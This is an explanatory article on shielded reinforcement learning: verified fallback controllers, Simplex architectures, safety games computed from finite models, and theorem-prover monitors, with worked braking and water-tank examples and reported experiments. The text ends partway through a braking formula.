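# Reinforcement learning with verified program fallbacks and shields

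## How a neural policy and a verified fallback share control

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act by trial and error. At each step the learner observes the *state* of its environment (for a car, its position and speed), chooses an *action* such as braking or accelerating, and receives a numerical *reward* that is high when things go well. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, and in many current systems the policy is a neural network. The learner does not know at first what its actions lead to, so it has to try some of them. This is called *exploration*.

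A bad action that is harmless in a simulator can wreck a physical machine or hurt somebody. One way to reduce this risk is to pair the neural network with a second controller, simple enough that engineers can prove it safe, and to run a check before every action. The network acts unless its next action could take the machine out of the region that the proof covers, in which case the simple controller acts instead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed an early version of this for learning systems in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), but control engineers had already been building similar systems for about twenty years.

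### Why a penalty is not enough

The simplest protection is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the car hits something. This makes accidents rarer but can't rule them out, partly because the learner discovers the penalty by crashing, and partly because training maximises average reward. Suppose a crash loses 100 points, and a shortcut gains 1 point but has a one in a thousand chance of causing a crash. The risk loses 0.1 points on average, so the best policy takes the shortcut. A larger penalty can make the shortcut a bad choice, but the network can still misjudge the danger in states it has never visited.

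In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) trained networks on ten simulated control tasks using a standard algorithm, DDPG, and a reward that penalised safety violations. The learner still broke the safety rule during training on eight tasks, including an average of 4,956 times per run in a car-racing task. Constrained policy optimization, an algorithm designed for safe exploration, also had violations on eight tasks. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared training with and without a run-time override on three simulated systems, in both cases rewarding movement towards a stable resting state. Two of the three systems moved much further from rest without the override.

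### The parts of a shield

A guarantee starts from a definition of what must not happen. The *unsafe set* contains the states that the designer has declared off limits, such as every state in which a car has reached a wall. Checking only that the next step stays out of the unsafe set is not enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash. A useful check has to block actions long before that point.

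To judge an action in advance, the designer needs a model of what it can lead to. Reinforcement learning normally describes the environment with probabilities, but a *worst-case model* simply lists, for each state and action, every next state that could follow. The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone on a grid. If the drone flies north in a southwest wind, it may end up in the cell to the north or the one to the northeast, and the worst-case model lists both, however unlikely the drift. Anderson and colleagues write this list as P#(s, a), for state s and action a, and require it to contain every state that can really follow. Extra states don't invalidate the proof, but they make it harder for an action to pass the check.

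The *neural policy* is the learned network, which proposes an action in each state. The *fallback* is the verified program or controller that acts when the proposal fails the check. The designer proves that the fallback has an *inductive invariant*, which is a set of states that includes every starting state, includes no unsafe state, and cannot be left while the fallback acts, whichever of the listed worst-case next states occurs. The car two feet from the wall cannot belong to such a set, because no fallback could keep it inside the set. The invariant depends on the fallback, so a car with weaker brakes has a smaller one. Finding a good invariant is the hard part, and methods for doing so differ greatly between systems.

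The *monitor* is the check made before each action. The *shield* is the monitor together with the replacement of refused actions, though some papers, including that of Anderson and colleagues, use the word for the fallback alone. An *intervention* is a step at which the shield replaces the network's action.

### The switching rule and why it is safe

Most designs of this kind follow one rule. Write f for the neural policy, g for the fallback and φ for the invariant. In state s:

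if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, execute f(s); otherwise execute g(s).

In words, the network's action goes ahead only if every next state that the model allows lies inside the invariant.

The combination is safe by induction. The system starts in φ, because φ contains all the starting states. Suppose it is in φ at some step. If the monitor accepts the network's action, every state that could follow is in φ. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback acts, and the designer has already proved that the fallback keeps the system in φ. Either way the next state is in φ, so the system is in φ at every step. Since φ contains no unsafe state, the system never reaches one.

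The argument does not depend on f, so it holds even if the network is half-trained, badly trained or random. This makes the scheme attractive for learning, because training changes the network thousands of times and the proof remains valid as long as g and φ stay the same. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point about control software in general, noting that verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex. Some shields apply the check earlier, removing unsafe actions before the network chooses. The induction then needs only the case for accepted actions, provided that at least one action always remains.

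The safety argument still depends on several assumptions. The worst-case model must cover the real environment, the unsafe set must include everything the designer cares about, and the monitor must know the current state. The fallback must also be ready in time, and faults in the network's software must not be able to corrupt it. Anderson and colleagues warn that writing a correct safety specification is hard, and that an inexpert user may have a false sense of security.

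### A car, a wall and two braking rates

A car is 10 m from a wall and moving towards it at 7 m/s. The controller picks a new action every half second, and the fallback is full braking. A car with speed v and braking rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so a natural invariant is the set of states in which that stopping distance is at most the distance left. Full braking keeps the car in this set. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² for one step, it slows to 4.5 m/s with 7.125 m left and needs 2.025 m to stop. The margin between the distance left and the stopping distance is 5.1 m both before and after the step.

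Suppose first that the engineers can guarantee braking of 5 m/s². The car needs 4.9 m to stop and has 10 m, so it starts inside the invariant. If the network proposes to coast, the car will be 6.5 m from the wall at the same speed and will still need 4.9 m, so the monitor allows the action. If the network proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car will be moving at 8 m/s with 6.25 m left and will need 6.4 m, so the monitor rejects the action. The car would be 15 cm short of the distance it needs, and even with full braking from that moment it would hit the wall at about 1.2 m/s.

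Now suppose the road may be wet and the engineers can count on only 3 m/s² of braking. The starting state is still inside the invariant, since the car needs 8.2 m to stop and has 10 m. Coasting is no longer acceptable, because the car would still need 8.2 m but would have only 6.5 m left.

| Action for the next half second | Speed after | Distance left | Needed at 5 m/s² | Needed at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
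| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 8 m/s | 6.25 m | 6.4 m, refused | 10.7 m, refused |
| Coast | 7 m/s | 6.5 m | 4.9 m, allowed | 8.2 m, refused |
| Brake gently at 2 m/s² | 6 m/s | 6.75 m | 3.6 m, allowed | 6.0 m, allowed |

With the stronger guarantee, the network may do anything from braking fully to accelerating at about 1.8 m/s². With the weaker one, it has to brake at about 1.4 m/s² or more. A shield is more *conservative* the more safe actions it refuses, and more *permissive* the fewer it refuses. If the road is dry and the brakes deliver 5 m/s², coasting is safe, and the shield with the weaker guarantee refuses it only because the proof had to allow for rain. The learner then can't collect any reward that coasting from this state would bring.

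Overestimating the brakes is worse. If the engineers assume 5 m/s² and the brakes deliver 3, the monitor lets the car coast to 6.5 m from the wall, and the car hits the wall at about 3 m/s even if the fallback takes over at once. The induction is still valid, but only for a car that can brake at 5 m/s².

A pessimistic braking rate shrinks the invariant, and so does an overly conservative fallback or a proof method that can handle only simple shapes. Hobbs and colleagues observe that for complex systems, the invariants engineers can write down explicitly are often far smaller than the largest possible one.

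### The older form: Simplex

Control engineers call this division of labour the Simplex architecture. It has an unverified high-performance controller (here, the neural policy), a simple safe controller (the fallback), and a decision module that switches between them (the monitor). *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the architecture to about twenty years earlier. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and upgrade control software while the system was running.

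Lui Sha called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity", a phrase that Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper of his. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with engineers who have a slow sorting routine they have verified and a fast one they cannot verify. They run the fast routine, check that its output is in order, which is quick to do, and use the slow one if the output is wrong or late. In physical control, nobody can check whether a command is "correct" in this way, so Sha's version checks the state the command would lead to and rejects the command if that state might be unstable. He gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the older 747. The aircraft should stay in states that the secondary controller could stabilize.

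Classical Simplex designs often use a coarser test than the switching rule above. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common one, which shrinks the safe region by the furthest the state could move in one time step and switches to the safe controller whenever the current state lies outside the smaller region. The test does not depend on the proposed action, so the margin must be wide enough for the worst possible action.

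In the best-documented success that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the fallback took over from a human pilot rather than a neural network. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system's designers had ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere", "prevent collisions". One pilot had told them that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, so an overcautious fallback can end up providing no protection.

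### Safe during training, safe in deployment, safe without the shield

The classical Simplex argument treats the complex controller as given. When that controller is a neural network still in training, "safe" can refer to three claims, each of which needs separate support.

*Safe while training* means that no unsafe state occurs while the network is still learning. This requires a fallback and an invariant before the first action, and a monitor that runs throughout training. Training counts as *verified exploration* when a safety proof covers every policy that acts in the environment, including unfinished ones. Designers usually achieve this with a *static shield*, which they fix before learning starts and never change. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes current tools of this kind, in which the shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions at every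 training step. A designer who replaces the fallback during training must prove that the new one is safe and ensure that the system is inside the new invariant when the change takes effect. Safety during training matters much less for a network that learns entirely in simulation, where crashes do no physical damage.

*Safe once deployed* means that the trained network, with the shield still attached, never reaches an unsafe state in use. A shield built only after training can provide this, but it leaves training unprotected. Anderson and colleagues point out that several earlier methods had this limitation. A safety proof for training applies to deployment only if the worst-case model also covers the deployment environment, and a model fitted to a dry test track does not cover a wet road.

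The induction relies on the fallback stepping in, so it doesn't show that the network would be safe without the shield. There are still reasons to want a network that is safe alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), for instance, notes that a network without a shield may be simpler to analyse. But a network can come to rely on being corrected. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents and tested them with the protection on and off. In a simulated two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, one group docked successfully in 92% of trials with it on and 34% with it off. Their average score fell from 2.02 to −22.39, and only the penalties for speeding are large enough to produce a score that low. On a pendulum task, agents from the same training set-up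 succeeded every time either way. The study concludes that agents sometimes become dependent, and that the random seed determines which ones do. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found something similar in a snake game. All the agents did about equally well with the shield on at test time, but with it off, the agent trained without a shield beat all those trained with one.

Without the shield, establishing safety would require verifying the network itself. Anderson and colleagues tried this in 2020, but state-of-the-art tools could not verify any of the networks from their ten tasks within half an hour.

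## Shields computed in advance from a finite model

In a Simplex system, engineers design the fallback themselves and then look for an invariant that it preserves. Alshiekh and colleagues replace both steps with a computation. The designer supplies a safety rule and a rough, finite model of the environment, and before learning starts, an algorithm works out which actions are safe in each state of the model. Bloem and others had proposed such shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to their surroundings. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to programs that learn.

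### The inputs: a safety rule and a finite model

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. The controller can only open or close the inlet valve. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. A heater keeps the water warm, and the learner has to find out by trial how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

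The designer writes this rule in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of steps. The operator G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The tank's rule has four parts, all of which must hold:

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

In the third line, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. The method accepts only *safety* rules, whose violations always show up after a finite number of steps. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety rule, because a drone that has not arrived yet might still arrive.

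A standard algorithm turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads one step at a time and stores only as much of the past as the rule requires. The tank's automaton has six ordinary states, which record whether the valve has been open or closed for one, two, or at least three seconds. It also has an error state for violations.

The other input is an *abstraction*, a coarse version of the environment with finitely many states. The tank's abstraction has 100 states, one for each litre. With the valve closed, the level can stay in its one-litre band or drop to the next band down. With the valve open, it can stay or rise by up to two bands. The abstraction is the worst-case model. It leaves out the heater because energy use does not affect safety.

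### Solving the game

The algorithm pairs every level band with every valve state, giving 600 combinations. It adds one state for any violation of the rule and another for any behaviour the abstraction excludes, for a total of 602 states.

Two imaginary players then move through these states. The environment player picks the next water level from those the abstraction permits, and the system player opens or closes the valve. The system player wins if the rule holds forever. This is a *safety game*, and its *winning region* is the set of states from which the system player can win whatever the environment player does.

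The algorithm finds the winning region by working backwards. It starts a list of lost states with the error state, then adds every state in which each available action could lead to a state already on the list. It repeats this until no more states can be added, and the states not on the list form the winning region. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the running time grows in proportion to the size of the game.

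In the automaton, any level below 1 litre is a violation. If the level is between 1 and 2 litres and the valve closed one or two seconds ago, the valve has to stay closed for another second and the level may fall below 1 litre, so those states are lost. If the level is between 2 and 3 litres and the valve closed one second ago, the next step may lead to one of those states, so this state is lost too. The search finds no more lost states at this end of the tank.

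Now suppose the valve has been open for at least three seconds and the level is between 3 and 4 litres. This state is in the winning region, because the controller can leave the valve open. It can't close the valve, however, as the worst case shows:

| Seconds after closing | What the rule requires | Closed at 3–4 litres | Closed at 4–5 litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay closed | 2–3 litres | 3–4 litres |
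| 2 | Stay closed | 1–2 litres | 2–3 litres |
| 3 | May open | Below 1 litre, violation | 1–2 litres, valve opens in time |

Once the valve is open, the level cannot fall, because at least 1 litre flows in each second and at most 1 flows out. The shield therefore keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. It also keeps a closed valve closed when the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could take the level past 99.

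The last step is to determine the allowed actions by applying the switching rule from the previous section, with the winning region as the invariant φ.

This method doesn't require a separate fallback program, because every state in the winning region has at least one action that keeps the system inside the region, whatever the environment does. Any fixed rule for choosing among the permitted actions can serve as the fallback. The winning region is the largest invariant the model allows, because a fallback that preserved a larger one would win from states that the algorithm has shown to be lost.

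Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always permits at least one action and that it interferes as little as possible. For any action the shield blocks, they construct an environment that fits the abstraction and in which the action creates some chance of a violation, whatever the learner does afterwards. That chance may be tiny, and the real environment may be a different one that also fits the abstraction. At 3.5 litres, for instance, closing the valve for three seconds would leave at least half a litre in the tank. This satisfies the original formula, which only requires a level above zero, but the shield blocks the action because its abstraction records the level only in whole litres.

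The shield is static, so its guarantee covers training as well as deployment, but only while the abstraction is right. If the real tank does something the abstraction excludes, such as gaining 3 litres in a second, the game counts as won for the system player from then on, and the construction, taken literally, permits every action. A shield of this kind would therefore need a separate alarm for model errors.

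### Two places to put the shield

The shield can go before the learner or after it. A *preemptive* shield, called a pre-shield in later work, lists the safe actions in each state, and the learner chooses from the list. A *post-posed* shield, or post-shield, lets the learner choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. The version of Alshiekh and colleagues' paper published at the AAAI conference in 2018 presents only the post-shield.

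A pre-shield leaves the final decision to the learner, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms can. A post-shield works with any algorithm, including a finished policy that no longer learns, and the policy needs no information about the shield. However, the replacement action may be a poor choice for the task. To reduce this problem, Alshiekh and colleagues let the learner submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. A later section covers how the learner should score an action that the shield replaced.

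### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on small simulated tasks, using a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. The Pac-Man task appears only in the conference version of their paper, and the Seaquest task only in the longer version.

| Task | What the shield had to prevent | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | Hitting walls, staying on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 s | Only the unshielded learners had negative rewards |
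| Robot on a 15×9 grid | Hitting walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | One of four shielded set-ups found the best path |
| Car driving round a block | Hitting walls | 2 s | Shielded car never crashed, unshielded car still crashed at the end |
| Water tank | Overflow, running dry, switching the valve too soon | Under 1 s | Both learners reached the best policy, the shielded one much sooner |
| Pac-Man on an 18×5 grid | Colliding with the ghost | Under 7 s | Shielded player cleared the maze from the first episode |
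| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Running out of oxygen, surfacing too early | Not stated | Same learning performance, no violations |

The shields worked on these tasks and often shortened learning, probably because the learner spent no time on disasters. Safety didn't guarantee a good policy, however. In the 15×9 grid, the shielded learner found the best path only when it could rank three actions and received no penalty for corrections, and otherwise it settled on a worse one. The conditions also favoured the shields, because the abstraction was exact in both grid worlds and so could not cause them to block safe actions.

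Seaquest is the most informative test for larger problems. The learner saw only the pixels of the screen, but the shield used the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. The shield's size therefore did not depend on the number of possible screen images. The experimenters could read those quantities from the simulator, whereas a real machine would have to measure them reliably.

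### Why large and continuous problems are difficult

The running time is proportional to the number of states, which multiplies with every quantity the model tracks. Two connected tanks of the kind above would need 600 × 600 = 360,000 states, and four would need about 130 billion. The usual remedy is to leave out of the model whatever doesn't affect safety. For a delivery drone, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the temperature and the goal position as examples.

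The designer has to divide continuous quantities into bands, and the shield must treat every value in a band as the worst one, which is why it blocks closing the valve at 3.5 litres. With narrower bands, the shield blocks fewer safe actions, but the model has more states. The shield also can't list every value of a continuous action such as a steering angle. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool that computes shields for *hybrid* systems, which combine continuous change with discrete switches. The tool also shrinks the decision tree that stores the shield, without changing any of the tree's decisions.

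### When no safe action exists

Solving the game can also show that no shield is possible. Suppose the tank's inflow could drop to half a litre per second while the outflow stayed at 1. The environment player could then drain the tank from any starting level, even with the valve open, so the winning region would be empty. Logicians call a rule *satisfiable* if it can hold in at least one possible course of events, and *realizable* if the controller can make it hold whatever the environment does. The tank's rule would still be satisfiable, since the inflow might stay high, but it would not be realizable.

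In a finite game, the algorithm determines whether the system can be kept safe from its starting state by checking whether that state is in the winning region. Shields for continuous systems often skip this check. They may use a solver to look for a safe action at each step, and the solver can fail in the middle of a run because no safe action exists.

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, move the check back to before deployment. They write the safety rules in an extension of temporal logic that can handle real numbers, and use a program to verify that for every possible sensor reading and every state of the shield's memory, some action satisfies all the rules. They call a shield with this property a *proper shield*. This check may never finish for the extended logic in general, so they restrict it to rules for which the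 relevant next values follow exactly from the current ones, and prove that it always finishes for these.

Their main test is a simulated robot that has to reach a target without a map. It senses obstacles with 23 distance beams and chooses how far to move and how much to turn. One set of rules forbids any movement that would cause a collision at the next step. A one-step check is enough here, unlike in the previous section's car example, because this robot has no momentum and can stop at once. Another rule forbids repeating recent actions in the same place, because a robot that only avoids collisions can end up rocking back and forth in front of an obstacle.

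The second rule can conflict with the first, since the robot may use up every safe action it has in a tight spot. Kim and colleagues measured how often this happened by running 500 episodes for each of several settings without checking realizability first. A shield that remembered 13 steps and divided the actions into only 3 cells ran out of safe actions in 288 episodes. A shield with 100 steps and 30 cells never did, so a tester might have approved it, but it failed the realizability check because situations with no safe action still existed.

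They then attached a realizable shield to agents that had already been trained, so this experiment covers deployment only. The table shows results for a well-trained agent and for the same agent without its distance readings, so that it drives almost blindly. The shield had the readings in both cases. Each figure is an average over 500 runs.

| Shield | Trained agent: reached target | Trained agent: collided | Blind agent: reached target | Blind agent: collided |
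|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 3% | 22% | 78% |
| Collision rules | 87% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Collision and repetition rules | 90% | 0% | 47% | 1% |
| Both, choosing the safe action closest to the agent's | 92% | 0% | 69% | 1% |

The shield did not reduce the trained agent's performance, and the repetition rule recovered some of the stalled runs. The remaining 1% of collisions happened because the robot could not see everything around it. Kim and colleagues say more beams would fix this. The proof covers only what the sensors detect, so it does not cover an obstacle between two beams.

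In a second test, four simulated agents had to swap sides without coming too close to one another. The shield raised the success rate from 53–66% to 93–97% and cut the collision rate from 35–49% to zero. The unshielded agents had never been trained to avoid collisions, though, so the comparison overstates how much a shield would help agents that had been.

The check requires a safe action in every state, including states that a shielded agent could never reach, so it may reject rules that would work in practice. Computing a replacement action fast enough for a real robot also remains an open problem. The program gives its optimizer a time limit and, if time runs out, uses any safe action the solver can find.

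### What current tools can do

The main tool for building shields from finite models of uncertain environments is Tempest, which Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues built on an existing program for analysing probabilistic models (*TEMPEST*, 2021). Tempest computes the lowest possible risk of an eventual violation after each action and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a user-chosen threshold. A threshold of zero permits only actions that stay in the winning region. If no action meets the threshold, a pre-shield permits the least risky ones, so the system keeps running but without the guarantee in those states.

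Tempest originally produced a table that users had to connect to their learning software themselves. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, published in June 2026, adds a Python library that attaches a pre-shield or a post-shield to Gymnasium, a standard interface for learning environments. The designer still has to supply a model, except for a family of grid worlds called MiniGridSafe, for which the library generates one automatically. These worlds can include slippery floors, controls that sometimes repeat an action, and other characters that chase the agent or patrol.

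The 2026 version also adds reliable risk calculations for *stochastic multiplayer games*, in which some events happen by chance and opponents control others. For an agent on a slippery floor with an adversary nearby, the shield can use a known probability of slipping while assuming that the adversary always makes the worst possible move for the agent. With a purely probabilistic model, the designer would have to guess how likely each of the adversary's moves is.

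*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compares training with and without pre-shields in two of these worlds, averaging five runs per setting. In the first, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. Agents shielded at risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% fell only a few times and earned high rewards early. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the second world, an adversary patrols the grid, and the shield's risk threshold was zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively.

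An unshielded learner doesn't always do so badly. In a similar test with two drones in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid the other and earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but it took far longer and had many collisions while learning. In the same article, when wind could push a drone off course, a shield that allowed no risk sent it on a long detour around a building, and its final reward was lower than with shields that accepted a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps.

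All these environments are small. Tempest stores every state of the model individually, which its developers say restricts shielding to small state spaces. They plan to use more compact representations. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, however, states that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states. That figure probably counts the states before features that don't affect safety are removed, because the paper cites the same earlier work for both the figure and this technique.

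## Fallbacks proved safe with a theorem prover

The shields in the previous section need a finite list of states, so the designer has to sort continuous quantities such as speed into bands. A theorem prover can treat speed and distance as real numbers, so one proof covers every value they can take. But a person has to write the model, find the invariant and sometimes guide the proof. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combines such a proof with a learning algorithm in a method called Justified Speculative Control (JSC).

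### Programs that include motion

A car's controller makes decisions at separate moments, but the car moves continuously between them. A *hybrid program* describes both in one small language:

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | Sets x to the value of e |
| x := * | Sets x to any real number |
| ?Q | Continues only if Q is true |
| a ∪ b | Runs either a or b |
| a ; b | Runs a, then b |
| a* | Repeats a any number of times, or not at all |
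| {x' = f(x) & Q} | Lets x change at the rate f(x), for any length of time while Q stays true |

Several of these lines allow more than one outcome. This gives the learner a choice in the part that describes the controller and lets the part that describes the physical world cover everything that might happen, so a hybrid program can serve as the worst-case model.

*Differential dynamic logic*, or dL, is a language for claims about hybrid programs. The formula [a]P means that P is true after every possible run of program a. Most safety claims have this form:

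init → [(ctrl ; plant)*] safe

Here ctrl contains the controller's options, and plant (the control engineer's word for the physical system) contains the equations of motion. The formula means that if the system starts in a state satisfying init, it satisfies safe after any number of rounds of ctrl followed by plant.

Fulton, Platzer and others built the prover KeYmaera X for this logic. To prove a claim about an endless loop, the user supplies a formula J that describes an inductive invariant, and the proof uses the induction from the first section. Here plant may stop at any time up to the next decision, so the proof also covers the moments between decisions.

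### The cruise control proof

The worked example of Fulton and Platzer is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another and must not hit it. The model tracks the gap between the cars, rpos, and the relative speed, rvel, which is positive when the gap is growing. At least once every T seconds, the controller sets the relative acceleration, racc. It has three options:

- racc := A, which pushes the cars apart, with no condition
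- racc := −B, which brings them together, if rpos + rvel·T − B·T²/2 ≥ (rvel − B·T)²/(2A)
- racc := 0, which keeps the relative speed, if rvel = 0

The second option amounts to accelerating towards the leader. The left side of its condition is the gap after T seconds of accelerating, and the right side is the distance the follower would then need to cancel the closing speed.

For example, if A = 3 m/s², B = 2 m/s² and T = 1 s, and the cars are 20 m apart and closing at 6 m/s, one second of accelerating would leave a gap of 13 m and a closing speed of 8 m/s. The follower would then need 10.7 m to stop closing, so the program permits accelerating. Another second of accelerating would leave a gap of 4 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s. The follower would then need 16.7 m, so the program forbids it. The learner has to choose racc := A, and the cars stop closing when they are 2.3 m apart.

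The proof must show that rpos ≥ 0 always holds if the system starts with rpos ≥ rvel²/(2A) and the constants are positive. The starting condition also works as the invariant J. While racc = A, the difference between the two sides of J stays constant, just as the margin stayed at 5.1 m in the first section's braking example. The condition on −B keeps J true while the cars get closer, and rpos and rvel don't change when racc and rvel are both zero.

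The proof covers every positive A, B and T, whereas a finite-state shield must be recomputed when the brakes change. But a person wrote the controller, and nothing ensures that it is as permissive as possible. In this model, the follower is not allowed to approach the leader at a steady speed even from a kilometre away, because it can hold its relative speed only when that speed is zero.

### Monitors derived from the proof

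KeYmaera X includes ModelPlex, a method that turns a hybrid program into two arithmetic tests that a computer can evaluate while the system runs. ModelPlex also produces a proof that the tests are correct.

The *controller monitor* tests whether ctrl permits a proposed action in the current state. For cruise control this mostly means evaluating the condition on −B. The *model monitor* tests whether plant could have produced the last step. If the controller chose racc and t seconds passed, the gap should now be rpos + rvel·t + racc·t²/2 and the relative speed should be rvel + racc·t.

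In JSC, the learner chooses only from the actions that the controller monitor accepts, so the method works as a pre-shield. The option racc := A is always accepted and acts as the fallback. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, every state the learner visits is safe, including during training. The result extends to the finished policy if the designer supplies a known-safe fallback for it.

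They tested JSC with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of the expected future reward for each action in each state. After training, they ran the learned policy from every starting state in which a safe policy existed, 12,848 in all. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

| Simulated road | Learner | Crashed | Lost the leader | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
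| Matches the model | JSC | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Plain Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Gap sometimes shrinks suddenly | JSC | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Gap sometimes shrinks suddenly | Plain Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The shield prevented every crash when the model was accurate, as the theorem guarantees. The JSC policy still drove poorly, losing the leader from 96% of the starting states. Plain Q-learning hardly improved between 1,000 and 100,000 steps, so the learner was probably too weak for the experiment to show how much the shield hurt performance.

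### When observations stop matching the model

If the model monitor fails, JSC lets the learner choose any action, including ones that the controller monitor would refuse. The proof that the listed actions are safe assumes that the world moves as plant describes. Once a step has contradicted plant, the proof is no longer a reason to prefer those actions, and a refused action might be the one that prevents a crash. Fulton and Platzer therefore consider the learner justified in speculating, which explains the method's name.

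No other guarantee applies in this period. The model monitor also detects a step that breaks the model only after that step has happened. When a later step fits the model again, the restrictions return, but the induction holds only if the car is also back inside the invariant, and the disturbance may have pushed it out.

In the second pair of rows in the table, the simulator shortened the gap by 2 units with 5% probability. JSC crashed from between 3 and 7 starting states, depending on the length of training, and Fulton and Platzer attribute all of these crashes to the simulated faults. They also tried rewarding the learner during speculation for moving back towards states that fit the model. This reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 3 to 2 with a 5% chance of a fault, and from 41 to 34 with a 50% chance. These are small differences on a very simple task.

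### Keeping several candidate models

JSC loses its guarantee when its only model fails. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several models, each with its own proof, controller monitor and model monitor. The learner may take only actions that the controller monitors of all the remaining models accept. After each step, the algorithm discards every model whose model monitor rejects the observed outcome.

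Suppose the designer of the car in the first section knows only that its brakes deliver a deceleration of 3, 4 or 5 m/s². At first the shield must assume the weakest brakes, so it blocks coasting when the car is 10 m from the wall. If the car then brakes hard and slows at 5 m/s², the shield can rule out the other two models and allow coasting in that state.

The system stays safe if one of the initial models is accurate and, at every step, at least one action is safe under all the remaining models. An accurate model always passes its own test, so the algorithm never discards it, and every action taken has passed its controller monitor. If the observations contradict every model, none remain to restrict the choice, and the algorithm as printed permits any action.

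A second version of the algorithm sometimes picks an action because its result will distinguish between the candidate models. Fulton and Platzer prove that it eventually keeps only the accurate model, provided that in every state some action is safe under all the models and rules out every wrong one.

The candidates come from what the 2019 paper calls *verification-preserving model updates*. Each update edits a model and its proof script together, so the new model arrives with a new proof. One update adds a disturbance to the equations of motion and widens the controller's margins to match. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. A third builds linear equations of motion from recorded data, together with a controller and a proof. (SPICE, which a later section covers, also learns its model from data.)

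The main experiment again used cruise control, with an unknown factor multiplying the car's acceleration. The factor stayed the same during an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no safety violations and collected more reward than JSC, which crashed 204 times. In a second task, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian. The algorithm restored its full set of models between the two stages because what it had learned about the intersection did not apply to the pedestrian.

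The 2019 simulations used discretized versions of the models, and Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand. The proof therefore did not cover the code that ran, although they note that a verified method exists for translating dL models into executable code.

### Reading the state from images

JSC assumes that the learner can observe the whole state directly, but a robot with a camera has to work out where objects are and will sometimes be wrong. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) described FOSSIL, a system that located objects by comparing the image with stored templates and then applied a logical safety monitor to their positions. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) used a neural object detector instead of template matching.

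They trained the detector before reinforcement learning began, using one picture of each object and one background. A program pasted the objects onto the background at different places and angles to produce training images. The detector has to find only the objects that matter for safety. The learned policy receives the whole image, so it can pursue goals that the safety model doesn't include.

The central assumption is that the detector places every such object within a distance ε of its true position. The proof then builds the error into the braking condition. For a measured gap d, speed v, braking rate B and proposed acceleration a lasting up to T seconds, the condition is:

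2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

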